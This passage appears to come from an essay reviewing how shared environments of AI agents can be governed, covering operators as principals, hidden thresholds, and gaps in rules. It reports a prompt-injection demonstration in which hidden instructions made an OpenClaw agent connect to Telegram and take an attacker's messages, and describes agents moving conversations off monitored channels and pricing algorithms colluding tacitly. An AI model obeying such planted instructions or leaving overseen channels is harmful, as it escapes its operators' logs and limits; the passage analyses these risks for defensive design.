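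Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on the limits of rules when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private. In general, no procedure can make every worthwhile deal happen, need no outside money and leave both sides willing to take part. In many buildings, the owner would pay for insulation and the tenants would get the lower bills, so they face the same problem when they bargain over the cost. A government subsidy can help because it relaxes the requirement to do without outside money.

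*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) considers networks that span the internet. Ruan draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list 64 functions that the institutions of an agent society should perform, such as settling disputes and enforcing rules, and finds at most 19% of them in the network of agents, tools and websites around OpenClaw. That percentage depends heavily on the list, which includes kinship. Parsons was describing human societies, and it isn't obvious that software agents need an equivalent. Ruan's more useful finding is that this network has plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, which fits what Reid and colleagues say about open environments.

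### The operator as another principal

Most of these proposals need an environment operator, who usually has aims too. The tenants' landlord, for example, saves fuel with his limit of 21 degrees. His limits and fines influence what every agent in the building does, so in the economic sense he is in effect another principal of them all. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that platforms could use caps or priority queues to stop rich users' agents from taking all the appointments. An operator with that much control could also use it for its own benefit. The paper suggests that a platform whose agents trust one another's recommendations could display more agent-written reviews to increase sales.

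An operator may even profit from ruining the resource. Suppose the operator of the shared stock charges a fee for each unit and plans to sell the business after two rounds. The agents take 100 units in that time if the quota is 10, but a quota of 15 lets them take 125 and leaves the buyer with an empty lake. GovSim can't show how agents would deal with such an operator because, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, it gives every agent the same rights. The simulation in that paper gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool.

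Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the operator is acting fairly. Reid and colleagues advise operators to hide the exact usage threshold that triggers an emergency limit, so that agents can't stay just below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead publish the sanctions and log each use. Publication is the better default when the operator has a stake in the outcome, because the operator could use a hidden threshold to slow a rival's agents and then blame the safety system. If a threshold must be secret, an outside auditor could see it and check that it applies equally to everyone.

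Giving users a vote on changes to the rules would also help, though Rehm's experiment suggests that whoever writes the ballot summary could sway the vote. The operator still owns the equipment and can suspend the rules, so they protect users only if a court or regulator can make the operator restore them, or if users can easily move to another environment.

### Gaps in the rules and ways around them

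Rules also miss conflicts that nobody foresaw. A lock on each file stops Alice's and Bob's agents from overwriting each other, but they can still make changes in different files that together break the program. Automatic tests would catch some of these errors, and a person or an arbiter would have to deal with the rest. Adding a rule for every past failure is not a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that very strict rules can also suppress the independence that makes agents useful.

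Agents may also leave the channel the rules cover. Reid and colleagues describe how a customer or their agent might ask a company's agent to follow a link and continue the conversation on another service, where the company's limits and logs don't apply. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent open a new connection to the messaging service Telegram and take messages from an attacker's bot. An operator can reduce this risk by letting agents connect only to approved services.

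Rules about messages won't stop agents that coordinate without them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with one another. To prevent this, an operator must monitor the prices themselves and have the power to act on what it finds.

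On an open network nobody has that power, and it can be hard to count the participants. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. If one person can run that many, a quota for each agent does little to limit that person, and an agent's good reputation may come from its own copies. An agent with a bad reputation can also return under a new name.

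The obvious remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person or company. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues say what is missing is an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Even if such a body existed, nobody could force every agent to carry an identity. Shops, banks and code repositories could refuse to deal with agents that had none. That would penalize an agent that needs to buy something, but not one used only to flood a public server.
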